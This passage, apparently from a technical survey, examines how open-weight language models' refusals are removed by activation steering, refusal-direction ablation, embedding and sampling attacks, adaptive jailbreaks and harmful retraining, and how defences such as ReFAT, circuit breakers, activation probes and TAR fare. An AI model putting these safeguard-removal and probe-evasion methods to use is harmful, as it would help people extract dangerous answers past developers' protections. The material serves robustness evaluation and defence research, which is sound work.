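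Utility falls slowly at first because an edit's random effects on different answers mostly cancel out. Suppose two wrong answers are equally likely, and the edit multiplies the weight of one by e^0.5 (1.65) and the other by e^−0.5 (0.61), relative to the correct answer. The total weight of the wrong answers then rises by only 13%. If the effects are twice as large, with factors of e^1 and e^−1, it rises by 54%.

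The table shows what the bounds give with c = 1, k = 0.5, a = 1 and an initial utility of 0.9.

| Edit size r | Score, starting at 0.9 | Score, starting at 0.99 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 2 | −0.48 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 3.16 | −0.93 | −0.47 | 0.80 |
| 5 | −1.00 | −0.98 | 0.69 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

An attacker who needs the model to keep a utility of at least 0.8 can use edits up to size 3.16. At that size, a model that originally refused 95% of harmful requests complies with about 97% of them, and one that refused 99.5% complies with about 74%. To keep its score above zero, a model would have to start with a score of 0.996, refusing 99.8% of harmful requests.

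Every number in the table after the first row is an upper limit, so the true values may be lower. A lower behaviour score would help the attacker, but the model could also lose much more utility than the bound requires. Under their assumptions, the theorems guarantee that refusals fall to a score of −0.93 or lower, and that no edit larger than 3.16 keeps the utility at 0.8. They don't guarantee that an attacker can reach that score while keeping a utility of 0.8.

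The second guarantee also depends on a, which Wolf and colleagues found to be at most 0.5. With a at 0.5, the bound allows a utility of 0.8 for edits up to a size of 5.3. At that size, even the model that started at 0.99 would have a score of about −0.99.

The coefficient c in the first theorem is also a problem, because Wolf and colleagues' proof gives half the value that the theorem states. If c were 0.5 instead of 1, an edit of size 3.16 would lower a score of 0.9 only to −0.11, and a score of 0.99 only to 0.79, which still means refusing almost 90% of the time. The example depends on the value of c, so measurements matter more here than the proof.

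Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B towards refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and steered its chat version the opposite way. They fitted the tanh curve and found values of the coefficient c between 0.5 and 3. An edit of size 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the score in every case. When they instead estimated c from how well the edit separated the two kinds of answer, they got only 0.1 to 0.4.

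The S-shaped curve in the harmful-request experiment also has a different cause from the S-shaped curve in the theorem. In the experiment, the model always chose its most likely next token, so each request switched abruptly from refusal to compliance at some edit size. The curve is smooth because it averages 100 requests that switched at different sizes.

To measure utility, Wolf and colleagues gave the same edited models multiple-choice questions on international law, medical genetics and computer science. The probability of the right answer fell roughly as the bound predicts, with k between 0.33 and 0.66, and the loss was still modest at an edit size of 2.5. Coding ability was also highest with no edit and declined slowly as edits grew in either direction. These results support the general picture that refusals fall at smaller edit sizes than utility does. But an attacker cares about the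 answer to the harmful request, and Wolf and colleagues checked only whether the model complied or refused. Their second theorem doesn't cover that answer, because it assumes a question unrelated to the edit.

### Steering strength in recent models

Later experiments judged the harmful answers. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, which tends to make a model misbehave on unrelated requests. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations, multiplied this vector by a strength, and added it to the original model's activations as it read the prompt and began its answer. A language model then scored the answers to 313 harmful requests for harmfulness and coherence.

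At an edit strength of 1, the model gave coherent harmful answers to 0.32% of the requests. This rose to 37.38% at a strength of 2.5, then fell to 12.78% at 3 and to zero at 5. The rate fell because the model stopped giving coherent answers. Its average coherence score dropped from 94.05 out of 100 at a strength of 1 to 4.30 at a strength of 5, where only four answers passed the coherence test. An evaluator who tried only a strength of 5 would miss that the model complied with more than a third of the requests at a strength of 2.5.

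The useful range was narrow for this vector, but the percentages depend on the set-up. In a separate run at a strength of 3, Cao and colleagues measured 23.32% instead of 12.78%. Across five other models at that strength, the rate of coherent harmful answers ranged from 11.18% on Gemma3-12B to 57.51% on Qwen2.5-32B. The vectors for different models have different lengths, so a strength of 3 isn't the same size of edit in each. In all six models, the steered original gave coherent harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned model that supplied the vector. On Llama3.1-8B, for example, the rates were 20.45% and 0.64%.

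*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found a wider usable range when it removed a chosen direction from Qwen3-8B's activations at strengths from 2 to 20. Most refusals persisted at a strength of 2, they were gone at 8, and the text became less coherent at 20. An attacker could therefore more than double the strength needed to end the refusals before noticing a loss of coherence.

The layer at which an edit is applied also affects how large it can be. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used steering as a defence, to make Llama-3.3-70B honest or compassionate despite instructions not to be. Adding a fixed vector worked best near layer 26 or 29 of 80, depending on the trait. Strong edits towards compassion severely damaged coherence when applied beyond layer 30.

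Herbster and colleagues also tried edits that adapt to each token. These leave an activation alone if it is already on the right side of a boundary, and otherwise move it only along the steering direction, either to a target value or to its mirror image across the boundary. The adaptive edits raised honesty and compassion about as much as the fixed vector, preserved general ability better and caused less repetition in long conversations. An attacker could use the same approach to skip tokens that don't need changing, and would then get more effect for the same loss of utility.

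Several studies found that edits can unintentionally weaken refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open models towards traits such as self-awareness, openness and coordination with other AIs. They used strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and tested harmful requests both on their own and in two simple prompt templates. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 4% to 42%, although most shifts on plain requests were below 15 points.

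Li and colleagues computed how far each steering vector pointed along the model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Under one of the two templates, this overlap explained 85% to 91% of the variation in how much each vector changed the success rate per unit of strength, except in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, where it explained 2%. Two vectors of similar strength could therefore have opposite effects on safety, depending on their direction.

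Even a steering vector for output format can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used vectors built from harmless data to steer three models towards producing JSON, a structured data format, or towards refusing fewer harmless requests. The steered models did better at the intended task but were easier to jailbreak, with attacks succeeding more than 80% of the time in some tests. The JSON edit only moves each activation's component along one direction to its average value when a prompt asks for JSON. This resembles the effect of an ordinary instruction, so a check for abnormally large activations would probably miss it.

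Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that steering made jailbreaks succeed more often. Averaged over several kinds of jailbreak and three steered traits, the success rate rose from 24.5% to 35.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 9.0% to 26.8% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 1.5% to 12.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. In the worst case for the Llama model, it rose from 4.7% to 51.2%. They used small steering strengths because the model's response is then roughly proportional to the strength, which agrees with the nearly linear start of Wolf and colleagues' curve.

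### Removing one direction

If refusal depends mainly on one direction, an attacker doesn't need a long vector. They can remove the part of the activation that lies along that direction and leave the rest alone:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The smallest edit that removes the component of the activation h along r̂ has size |h · r̂|. This can't exceed the length of the activation and is usually far smaller, since most of an activation's content has nothing to do with refusal. For example, if the activation has length 100 and its cosine with the refusal direction is 0.25, the edit has size 25 and turns the activation by about 14 degrees.

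In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed a single direction from chat models' activations at every layer and every token. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, while the edited models refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless instructions. Although the edit covers every layer, each step after the first only has to remove what the previous layer put back along the direction. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) treat adding a vector and removing a direction as special cases of rotating an activation within a plane, which also suggests that a small rotation may be enough to change a model's behavior.

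A small edit can still do damage if it leaves the activation somewhere unusual. In small early experiments for *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) saw performance fall significantly when they set the activation's component along the refusal direction to zero. They instead set it to the average for harmless prompts, which isn't necessarily zero. If that average were 10 in the example above, the edit would have size 15, compared with 25 for full removal, and would turn the activation by about 9 degrees. It would also leave the activation closer to its normal range.

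Whether a perturbation limit would block this edit depends on the activation. In the example, a limit of 0.1 of the activation's length would stop it and a limit of 0.2 would not. The edit that gives the attacker the result is far smaller than one that would make normalization erase the prompt.

Yu and colleagues also found that text attacks work similarly. They compared the activations of 400 harmful requests before and after applying GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks. The successful attacks shifted the activations away from the refusal direction much more than chance would explain. When they restored the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working.

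Later work has qualified the claim that one direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) covers eleven categories of refusal, including those based on safety and those based on the model's lack of an ability. The categories had different directions, and removing one left other refusal components in place. Li and Kasneci had the same difficulty when they tried to make steering vectors safer. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing the standard refusal direction from the steering vector lowered the average success rate only from 35.0% to 33.6%. Removing a direction they had learned for the purpose lowered it to 15.7%, below the rate with no steering.

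An attacker who removes more directions has to find more of them, but the edit is not necessarily large. The sizes of perpendicular edits combine by the Pythagorean theorem, so removing four components of size 15 is an edit of size 30, and removing ten is an edit of size 47. For an activation of length 100, both edits are still much smaller than the vector itself. How much utility the model loses depends more on whether the removed directions also carry content that the answer needs than on the size of the edit.

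### Training a model to refuse without the direction

If text attacks and activation edits both suppress the refusal direction, a developer can train the model to refuse while the direction is missing. Yu and colleagues do this with refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). During some of the training steps on harmful requests, they remove the refusal direction from the activations at every layer and train the model to refuse anyway. As in CAT, they mix in ordinary requests to preserve utility.

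The refusal direction changes as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. At test time the model runs with nothing removed. ReFAT needs no search because it calculates its perturbation directly. It takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per training step, about a ninth of the passes that CAT and latent adversarial training take. R2D2 takes far more than either.

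Yu and colleagues justified the shortcut by testing whether the refusal direction is close to the worst possible perturbation. They compared it with 99 random vectors of the same length, and directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. This is a weak comparison because random vectors are unlikely to align closely with any particular harmful direction. A high rank among them doesn't show that a proper search would find nothing worse.

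The test results are more informative. Yu and colleagues used 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three automatic judges. The table gives attack success rates, including the rate for an attack that sets the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless requests.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Direction removal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 65.9 |
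| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 65.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 63.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 65.2 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 58.9 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% | 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B, ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 58.2 |
| Gemma-7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% | 52.0 |
| Gemma-7B, CAT | 14.9% | 14.8% | 64.4% | 50.9 |
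| Gemma-7B, ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 52.4 |

CAT and latent adversarial training made GCG much less successful. They helped far less against direction removal, which still succeeded on 36.5% to 67.2% of requests. On Llama-3-8B, the latent adversarial training model resisted GCG best but did worse than CAT against direction removal. The success rate of text attacks on a model is therefore a poor predictor of how it will respond to activation edits.

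ReFAT reduced the success rate of direction removal to between 10.4% and 21.1%, with almost no drop in MMLU scores. It also did at least as well as CAT against PAIR on all three models, though CAT was slightly better against GCG on Llama-3-8B. With the direction removed, the original Llama model often opened in a friendly, compliant tone and then gave a harmful answer, whereas the ReFAT version often opened in the same tone but then declined or explained why the request was harmful. Training had apparently taught it to refuse without relying on its first few words.

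GCG prompts that made the Llama model answer in Italian or heavy slang could still succeed, perhaps because Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from harmless instructions in ordinary English. They suggest using a wider range of instructions.

Direction removal also tests only one particular edit, the one ReFAT trains against. An attacker could look for other directions, remove several at once or optimize an edit of any size for the request at hand. ReFAT may have moved the refusal into directions that are harder to find, or it may have spread it over so many that removing them spoils the answer. Yu and colleagues' tests don't show which of these happened. The difference matters because the attacker would end up with a less useful model only in the second case.

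## Why tests with a weak attacker overstate robustness

A low attack success rate can mean that the model resists the attack, or that the tester didn't search well enough to find an edit that works. Anyone who has the weights can keep searching, so a developer who wants to release the weights needs to know which explanation is correct.

### A check from image classification

Researchers who attack image classifiers can detect a weak attack by removing the limit on the size of the change and checking whether the attack succeeds on every image. It should, because an attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and "dog" is then the correct answer. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues says that if an unlimited attack succeeds less than 100% of the time, the tester is applying it incorrectly. Even with a limit, robustness can be impossible if the limit is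 too large. If every pixel may change by half its range, the attacker can turn any image solid grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists five signs that a defence has only made the gradients useless to the attacker: an unlimited attack fails, one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps, attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, random sampling finds adversarial examples, and a larger limit doesn't raise the success rate.

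A search that succeeds without a norm limit may still be too weak to find the small changes that matter under a limit, although one that fails without a limit is certainly poor. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that injects random noise and shows none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation. The defence was still vulnerable to attackers who allowed for the randomness when estimating the gradient.

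### Where the check carries over to language models

An attacker with no norm limit can always change an image classifier's output from "cat" to "dog" by replacing the picture of a cat with one of a dog. The closest equivalent for a language model is to put the harmful answer in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. A judge might count that as a success, but the attacker would learn nothing. A useful attack has to produce a coherent, harmful and correct answer that the attacker didn't already have, and no general argument shows that vectors producing such an answer exist. If a model never learned how to do something, even a perfect search over its embeddings may fail.

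An unlimited attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time on a language model therefore suggests that the search may have been weak, but doesn't prove it. The tester can check by running the same attack on the model without the defence. If the attack often fails there too, on requests that the model answers once its refusals are removed, the search is probably at fault.

Another rule from image research is that an attack's success rate should never fall as the limit grows, since a larger ball contains every smaller one. In Cao and colleagues' steering results, coherent harmful answers were common at a strength of 2.5 and gone at 5. This doesn't break the rule, because they fixed the strength in each run, and an attacker with a limit of 5 could still choose 2.5. A fair test of a limit would use the best strength within that limit for each request.

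### How circuit breakers work

The best-documented case of a weak search is the first evaluation of circuit breakers, a defence introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024). Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the model can still write the harmful text if an attacker gets past the refusal. Circuit breakers are meant to disrupt the activations that produce that text, so that the output becomes incoherent whatever method the attacker used.

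Their main technique, representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. One contains harmful material, and the other, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations that the model should handle as before. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the activation h_old for each text, and the model in training supplies h_new. The loss is

loss = c_s × max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) + c_r × ‖h_new − h_old‖

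The first term is the rerouting loss, which applies to harmful text. It falls as the new activation turns away from the old one, and it reaches zero when the two are at right angles. The second term is the retain loss, which applies to the retain set and penalizes any change in the activation. For example, if h_old is (3, 4), a new activation of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 with h_old, so the rerouting loss is 0.96. A new activation of (−4, 3) has a rerouting loss of zero. On a retain text, the same change from (3, 4) to (−4, 3) would give a retain loss of √50, or about 7.1.

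The weight c_s falls by half during training, while c_r rises from zero to the same final value. Training took 150 steps and 20 minutes on one GPU. Zou and colleagues found it practical to delete the harmful requests and keep only the harmful replies, so that the activations would come from harmful writing and not from refusing.

This method has no perturbation search and no ε. Zou and colleagues also set no norm limit on their embedding attack, which optimized free vectors appended to the prompt. The table gives some success rates from their tests.

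| Attack | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Appended embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Activation steering | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |

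Scores on a test of conversation quality fell by less than 1%, so the result looked like a large gain in safety with almost no loss of quality.

The table gives reasons to doubt the strength of the embedding attack, because an attack with more access should normally do better. It succeeded on only 80.4% of requests against the undefended Llama-3, fewer than prefilling, which involves no search. Against the defended Mistral, it did worse than PAIR, which can only write text.

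Averaging over attacks also overstates robustness. Zou and colleagues report that circuit breakers cut compliance by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama-3, averaged over all the attacks they tried. But an attacker can pick whichever attack works on a given request. The 2019 guide recommends counting a request as broken if any attack breaks it, and by that measure attacks break the defended Mistral on at least 23.3% of requests.

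### The re-test

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the embedding attack on the released models. They changed the optimizer, the starting point of the vectors and the number of responses they checked.

| Version of the attack | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
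| The same, counting any of 20 responses | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes needed no extra computation, and Schwinn and Geisler did no tuning. Their attack also succeeded on every request against three undefended models, so it passed the sanity check that the original attack had failed.

The two groups disagree less about the threat model than you might infer from their numbers. Zou and colleagues call the embedding attack "an unrealistically strong threat model for LLMs". Schwinn and Geisler agree for proprietary models, whose users normally can't submit their own vectors, but consider the attack relevant to open ones. Zou and colleagues had published their models, so anyone could download them and append vectors. They also presented their embedding and activation attacks as stand-ins for worst-case attackers. The 9.6% doesn't matter much either way if the threat is unrealistic, but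 for it to be evidence about the worst case, the search has to be good enough to approach that case.

### What counting twenty responses does

The last row of the re-test combines a better search with more chances to succeed. If each response independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 20 is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

An attack that fails nine times in ten on a single try succeeds about seven times in eight if it gets 20 independent tries and any success counts. The 20 responses in the re-test were not independent, since they came from successive points of one search, but counting any success among them has the same kind of effect.

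The 88% also assumes that every request is equally vulnerable. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance per try vary between requests according to a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and an average of α / (α + β). The share of requests broken after N tries is then

1 − [β / (α + β)] × [(β + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + N − 1) / (α + β + N − 1)]

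The average chance per try is 10% in every row of the next table, but the result after 20 tries depends heavily on how that 10% is spread.

| Chance per try | Requests broken after 20 tries |
|---|---|
| 10% for every request | 88% |
| Moderately spread out (α = 1, β = 9) | 69% |
| Near zero for most requests, near one for a few (α = 0.1, β = 0.9) | 31% |
| 100% for one request in ten, zero for the rest | 10% |

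A single-try success rate is a poor guide to how often an attacker succeeds with repeated tries. Feng and colleagues show that, for large N, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries shrinks in proportion to 1/N^α. If 60% of requests survive 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 24% survive 1,000 tries, because 0.6 × 0.1^0.4 ≈ 0.24. Using 100 tries per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries to within 2 percentage points on average, while the baseline was off by 12.

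The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that only makes random changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

The text attack in *SALSA* (2026) also succeeded more often with more attempts. It trains a generator on adversarial suffixes that worked on three other models, then samples new suffixes to use on Llama-2-13B. It succeeded on 5% of requests with one sample, 48% with 15, 84% with 50 and 96% with 100. If every sample had an independent 5% chance on every request, the rates with 15, 50 and 100 samples would be 54%, 92% and 99%. The measured rates are lower, as we would expect if some requests are harder than others. Even 100 samples took less than a tenth of a second per prompt.

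Sampling also takes much less computation than searching. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, calculate that one step of GCG takes about as much computation as generating 92 responses of 256 tokens each. They ran GCG on 100 HarmBench requests and compared the attack's success when sampling one response and when sampling 50.

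| Model | 1 response | 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama-2 7B, trained to recover after a compliant opening | 4% | 52% |
| Llama-3 8B, circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one response and less safe with 50. The circuit-breaker model is barely safer than the Llama-2 model with one response but far safer than all the others with 50, so its protection against this particular attack did not result from counting only one response.

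Even without an attack, a model may answer a harmful request if the request is sent enough times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plain harmful requests to five models 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled responses was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An attack's success rate over many responses should therefore be compared with the rate for the same number of responses without an attack.

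Generating 10,000 responses per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also sampled from a version of the model that they had steered towards compliance. They then weighted each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

chance of harm ≈ average of [ p_original(response) / p_steered(response) ], counting harmless responses as zero

For instance, if 300 of 1,000 steered responses are harmful and the original model is a thousand times less likely than the steered model to write each of them, the original model's estimated chance of a harmful response is 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003 per try. At that rate, the chance of at least one harmful response in 10,000 tries is 95%. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 steered samples agreed with the rates from 10,000 ordinary ones.

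There is no settled number of tries that a test should allow. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that much of the increase came between small and moderate numbers of responses, and concluded that moderate sampling is often enough. Angell and colleagues found that the ranking of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B reversed only after 1,000 samples per request. A hosted service can slow down or ban a user who repeats a harmful request thousands of times. Nobody can do that to someone running the model at home, but that person still has to pick out the good answer from the bad ones, which is hard without knowing the subject.

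### Judges that accept nonsense

An automatic judge decides whether each response is harmful, and its mistakes accumulate over repeated tries, as successful attacks do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 18% of requests will appear broken after 20 tries even if the model never misbehaves. With 10,000 tries, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would make 63% of requests appear broken. The judge in Angell and colleagues' work must have had a lower error rate than that on Olmo's responses, because only 17.9% of requests had any flagged response.

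Schwinn and Geisler used HarmBench's judge and checked some of its verdicts by hand. Among 20 random responses, they found one false positive, for a request that had also drawn harmful responses. Among 20 responses that the judge had marked harmless, they found three that were harmful. They concluded that the judge had probably not inflated their success rate. The check supports that conclusion, but the samples were small.

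An independent re-test found a much larger effect. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, attacked Llama-3-8B models with a variant of Zou and colleagues' embedding attack. They tried six settings on each of 41 requests and kept the most harmful response. On the circuit-breaker model, the attack succeeded on 90.24% of requests according to HarmBench's judge and 29.27% according to StrongREJECT, a judge that scores how useful the answer would be. On the undefended model, the rates were 100% and 90.24%, respectively.

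Simko and colleagues attribute the gap to the HarmBench judge, which tends to rely on the opening of a response even when the rest is nonsense. Circuit breakers are designed to make harmful answers collapse into nonsense, so this judge is especially likely to overstate the success of attacks on them. The 100% in the re-test by Schwinn and Geisler may therefore include some answers that would be useless to an attacker. However, they used a different and probably better search, so the 29.27% does not correct their figure. The judge may also overstate attacks on the undefended model, though by less, since the attack failed on four of its 41 requests according to StrongREJECT.

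The choice of settings also affected which defence appeared more robust. Under one setting, StrongREJECT counted 2% of requests as broken on the circuit-breaker model and 20% on RepBend, a related defence. Under another, the rates were 12% and 2%. Schwinn and colleagues warn that even a new version of the same proprietary judge can change measured robustness drastically.

### Small limits and weak searches

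A test can overstate robustness because its limit on edit size is too small or because its search is too weak, and the two errors need different fixes. Suppose the smallest edit that makes a model comply with a particular harmful request has size 3. A tester with a limit of 1 will find nothing and can correctly conclude that the model resists edits up to size 1, but that resistance won't stop an attacker who can make an edit of size 3. A tester with no limit and a poor optimizer may also find nothing, but would be wrong to conclude that the model resists unlimited edits.

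The models trained with CAT and CAPO are examples of the first error if a reader assumes that their robustness inside the epsilon-ball also holds once the weights are released. Circuit breakers are an example of the second error. Their test had no norm limit, so raising the limit could not have exposed the problem.

The errors can also occur together. A search with few steps limits the size of the change even without ε, so the tester may remove ε and see little difference. The Carlini guide suggests doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate rises, and trying at least ten random starting points. It also argues that hardly any realistic threat model would allow an attacker 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Plotting success against the size of the change helps to tell the errors apart. If the curve climbs to 100% at larger sizes, the defence has widened the margin,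 and the tester can report how large a change the attacker needs. If it levels off early, the cause is probably a weak search or answers that the model can no longer give.

### Adaptive attacks since 2025

An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

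Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write jailbreak prompts, and it succeeded against circuit breakers on 100% of the HarmBench requests. This attack only writes text, so the objection that embedding attacks are unrealistic doesn't apply to it. The GCG runs by Beyer and colleagues reached only 11% on a circuit-breaker model with 50 responses per request, which shows how much the result depends on the kind of search. Nasr and colleagues say they checked all their attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors.

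Their other results follow the same pattern. A fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, while an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks on MELON, which looks for injections by running the model a second time with a different task, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% when the attacker did. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 human contestants together found a successful attack for every scenario.

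Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. A defence that raised the computing time needed to break a model from a second to a day would look the same in their results as no defence. They don't count such a gain as security, though it might still deter casual users. They also didn't test any model trained with CAT or latent adversarial training. They say that only adversarial training that searches for attacks inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and then only against the kinds of attack in that search.

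Defences that monitor activations have had similar problems. Zou and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and stops the response if they look harmful. It cut the success rate of their embedding attack to between 12% and 17%, but they acknowledge that the attacker didn't know about the probe. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes later attacks that search for both a harmful answer and normal-looking activations, and that consistently get past such monitors. It treats these attacks and the circuit-breaker re-test as the standard that new activation-based defences have to meet. Someone running the model on their own computer wouldn't need such an attack, because they could switch the probe off.

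Developers can try to test a defence adaptively and still use attacks that are too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen image defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

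## How safeguarded open-weight models fare without a norm limit

Some safeguards are meant to keep working after a model's release. Researchers usually test them without limiting the size of a change, but do limit other things, such as training steps, data or lost utility.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, testing nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen are ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The other five are versions of Llama-3-8B with an added defence: circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, ReFAT, a relative of circuit breakers called CRL, and TAR, which trains a model to withstand retraining.

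Eight of the nine attacks retrain the weights. Six of these use harmful examples. The other two use only harmless text, to represent a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. The ninth attack leaves the weights unchanged and optimizes free vectors in the prompt, as Schwinn and Geisler did.

The StrongREJECT judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how far it complied and how specific and convincing it was. For each pair of model and retraining attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of training settings. They discarded any that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro by more than a tenth, and kept the most harmful of the rest. Without this rule, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one attack scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

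For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 within the utility limit. Worst-case harmfulness for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters was between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models did no better. The same kind of retraining brought Llama-3-70B to 0.93 and Llama-3-8B to 0.83.

Most of the defences made little difference. Across the malicious attacks, undefended Llama-3-8B and the CRL version both averaged 0.85. After those attacks, the versions with CRL, ReFAT, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training refused about 10% of harmful requests, roughly the same as the undefended model. The TAR version still refused 38%, and its worst-case score was 0.12 lower. But it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that gap arose because it often failed to answer with a letter, but it still scored only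 24% when a language model graded its answers.

The attack with free vectors raised harmfulness only mildly on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. It had no norm limit, but its settings still limited how far the vectors could move. Each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a retraining attack, so Hossain and colleagues used one fixed group of settings without tuning them. With those settings, 100 signed steps can move each number in a vector by at most 0.1. A vector of 4,096 numbers can therefore move a distance of at most 6.4, which is a hundred times as far as CAT's training search can go. Because the search was limited and untuned, the mild result is weak evidence of robustness, especially since Schwinn and Geisler had already broken the circuit-breaker model with free vectors.

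TamperBench also shows how much a defence's apparent strength depends on the attacker's budget. The Booster defence trains a model so that a step of harmful retraining has less effect. Hossain and colleagues tuned it against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, the tuned defence cut the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model they tuned still scored at least 0.82.

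### Training against retraining

TAR (tampering attack resistance) extends adversarial training from activations to weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, minimize

λ_TR × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights that an attacker would have after retraining the model on harmful data. L_TR is high if those weights are dangerous, L_retain is high if the model has lost ordinary abilities, and the λ values set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how the result of retraining depends on the starting weights would take too much computation, so the trainer treats the change in the weights as a fixed perturbation, much as CAT does with a perturbed embedding. The simulated attacks run for 64 steps, so the perturbations are limited by the number of retraining steps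 instead of by an ε.

The choice of L_TR mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to keep the attacker's loss high, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better.

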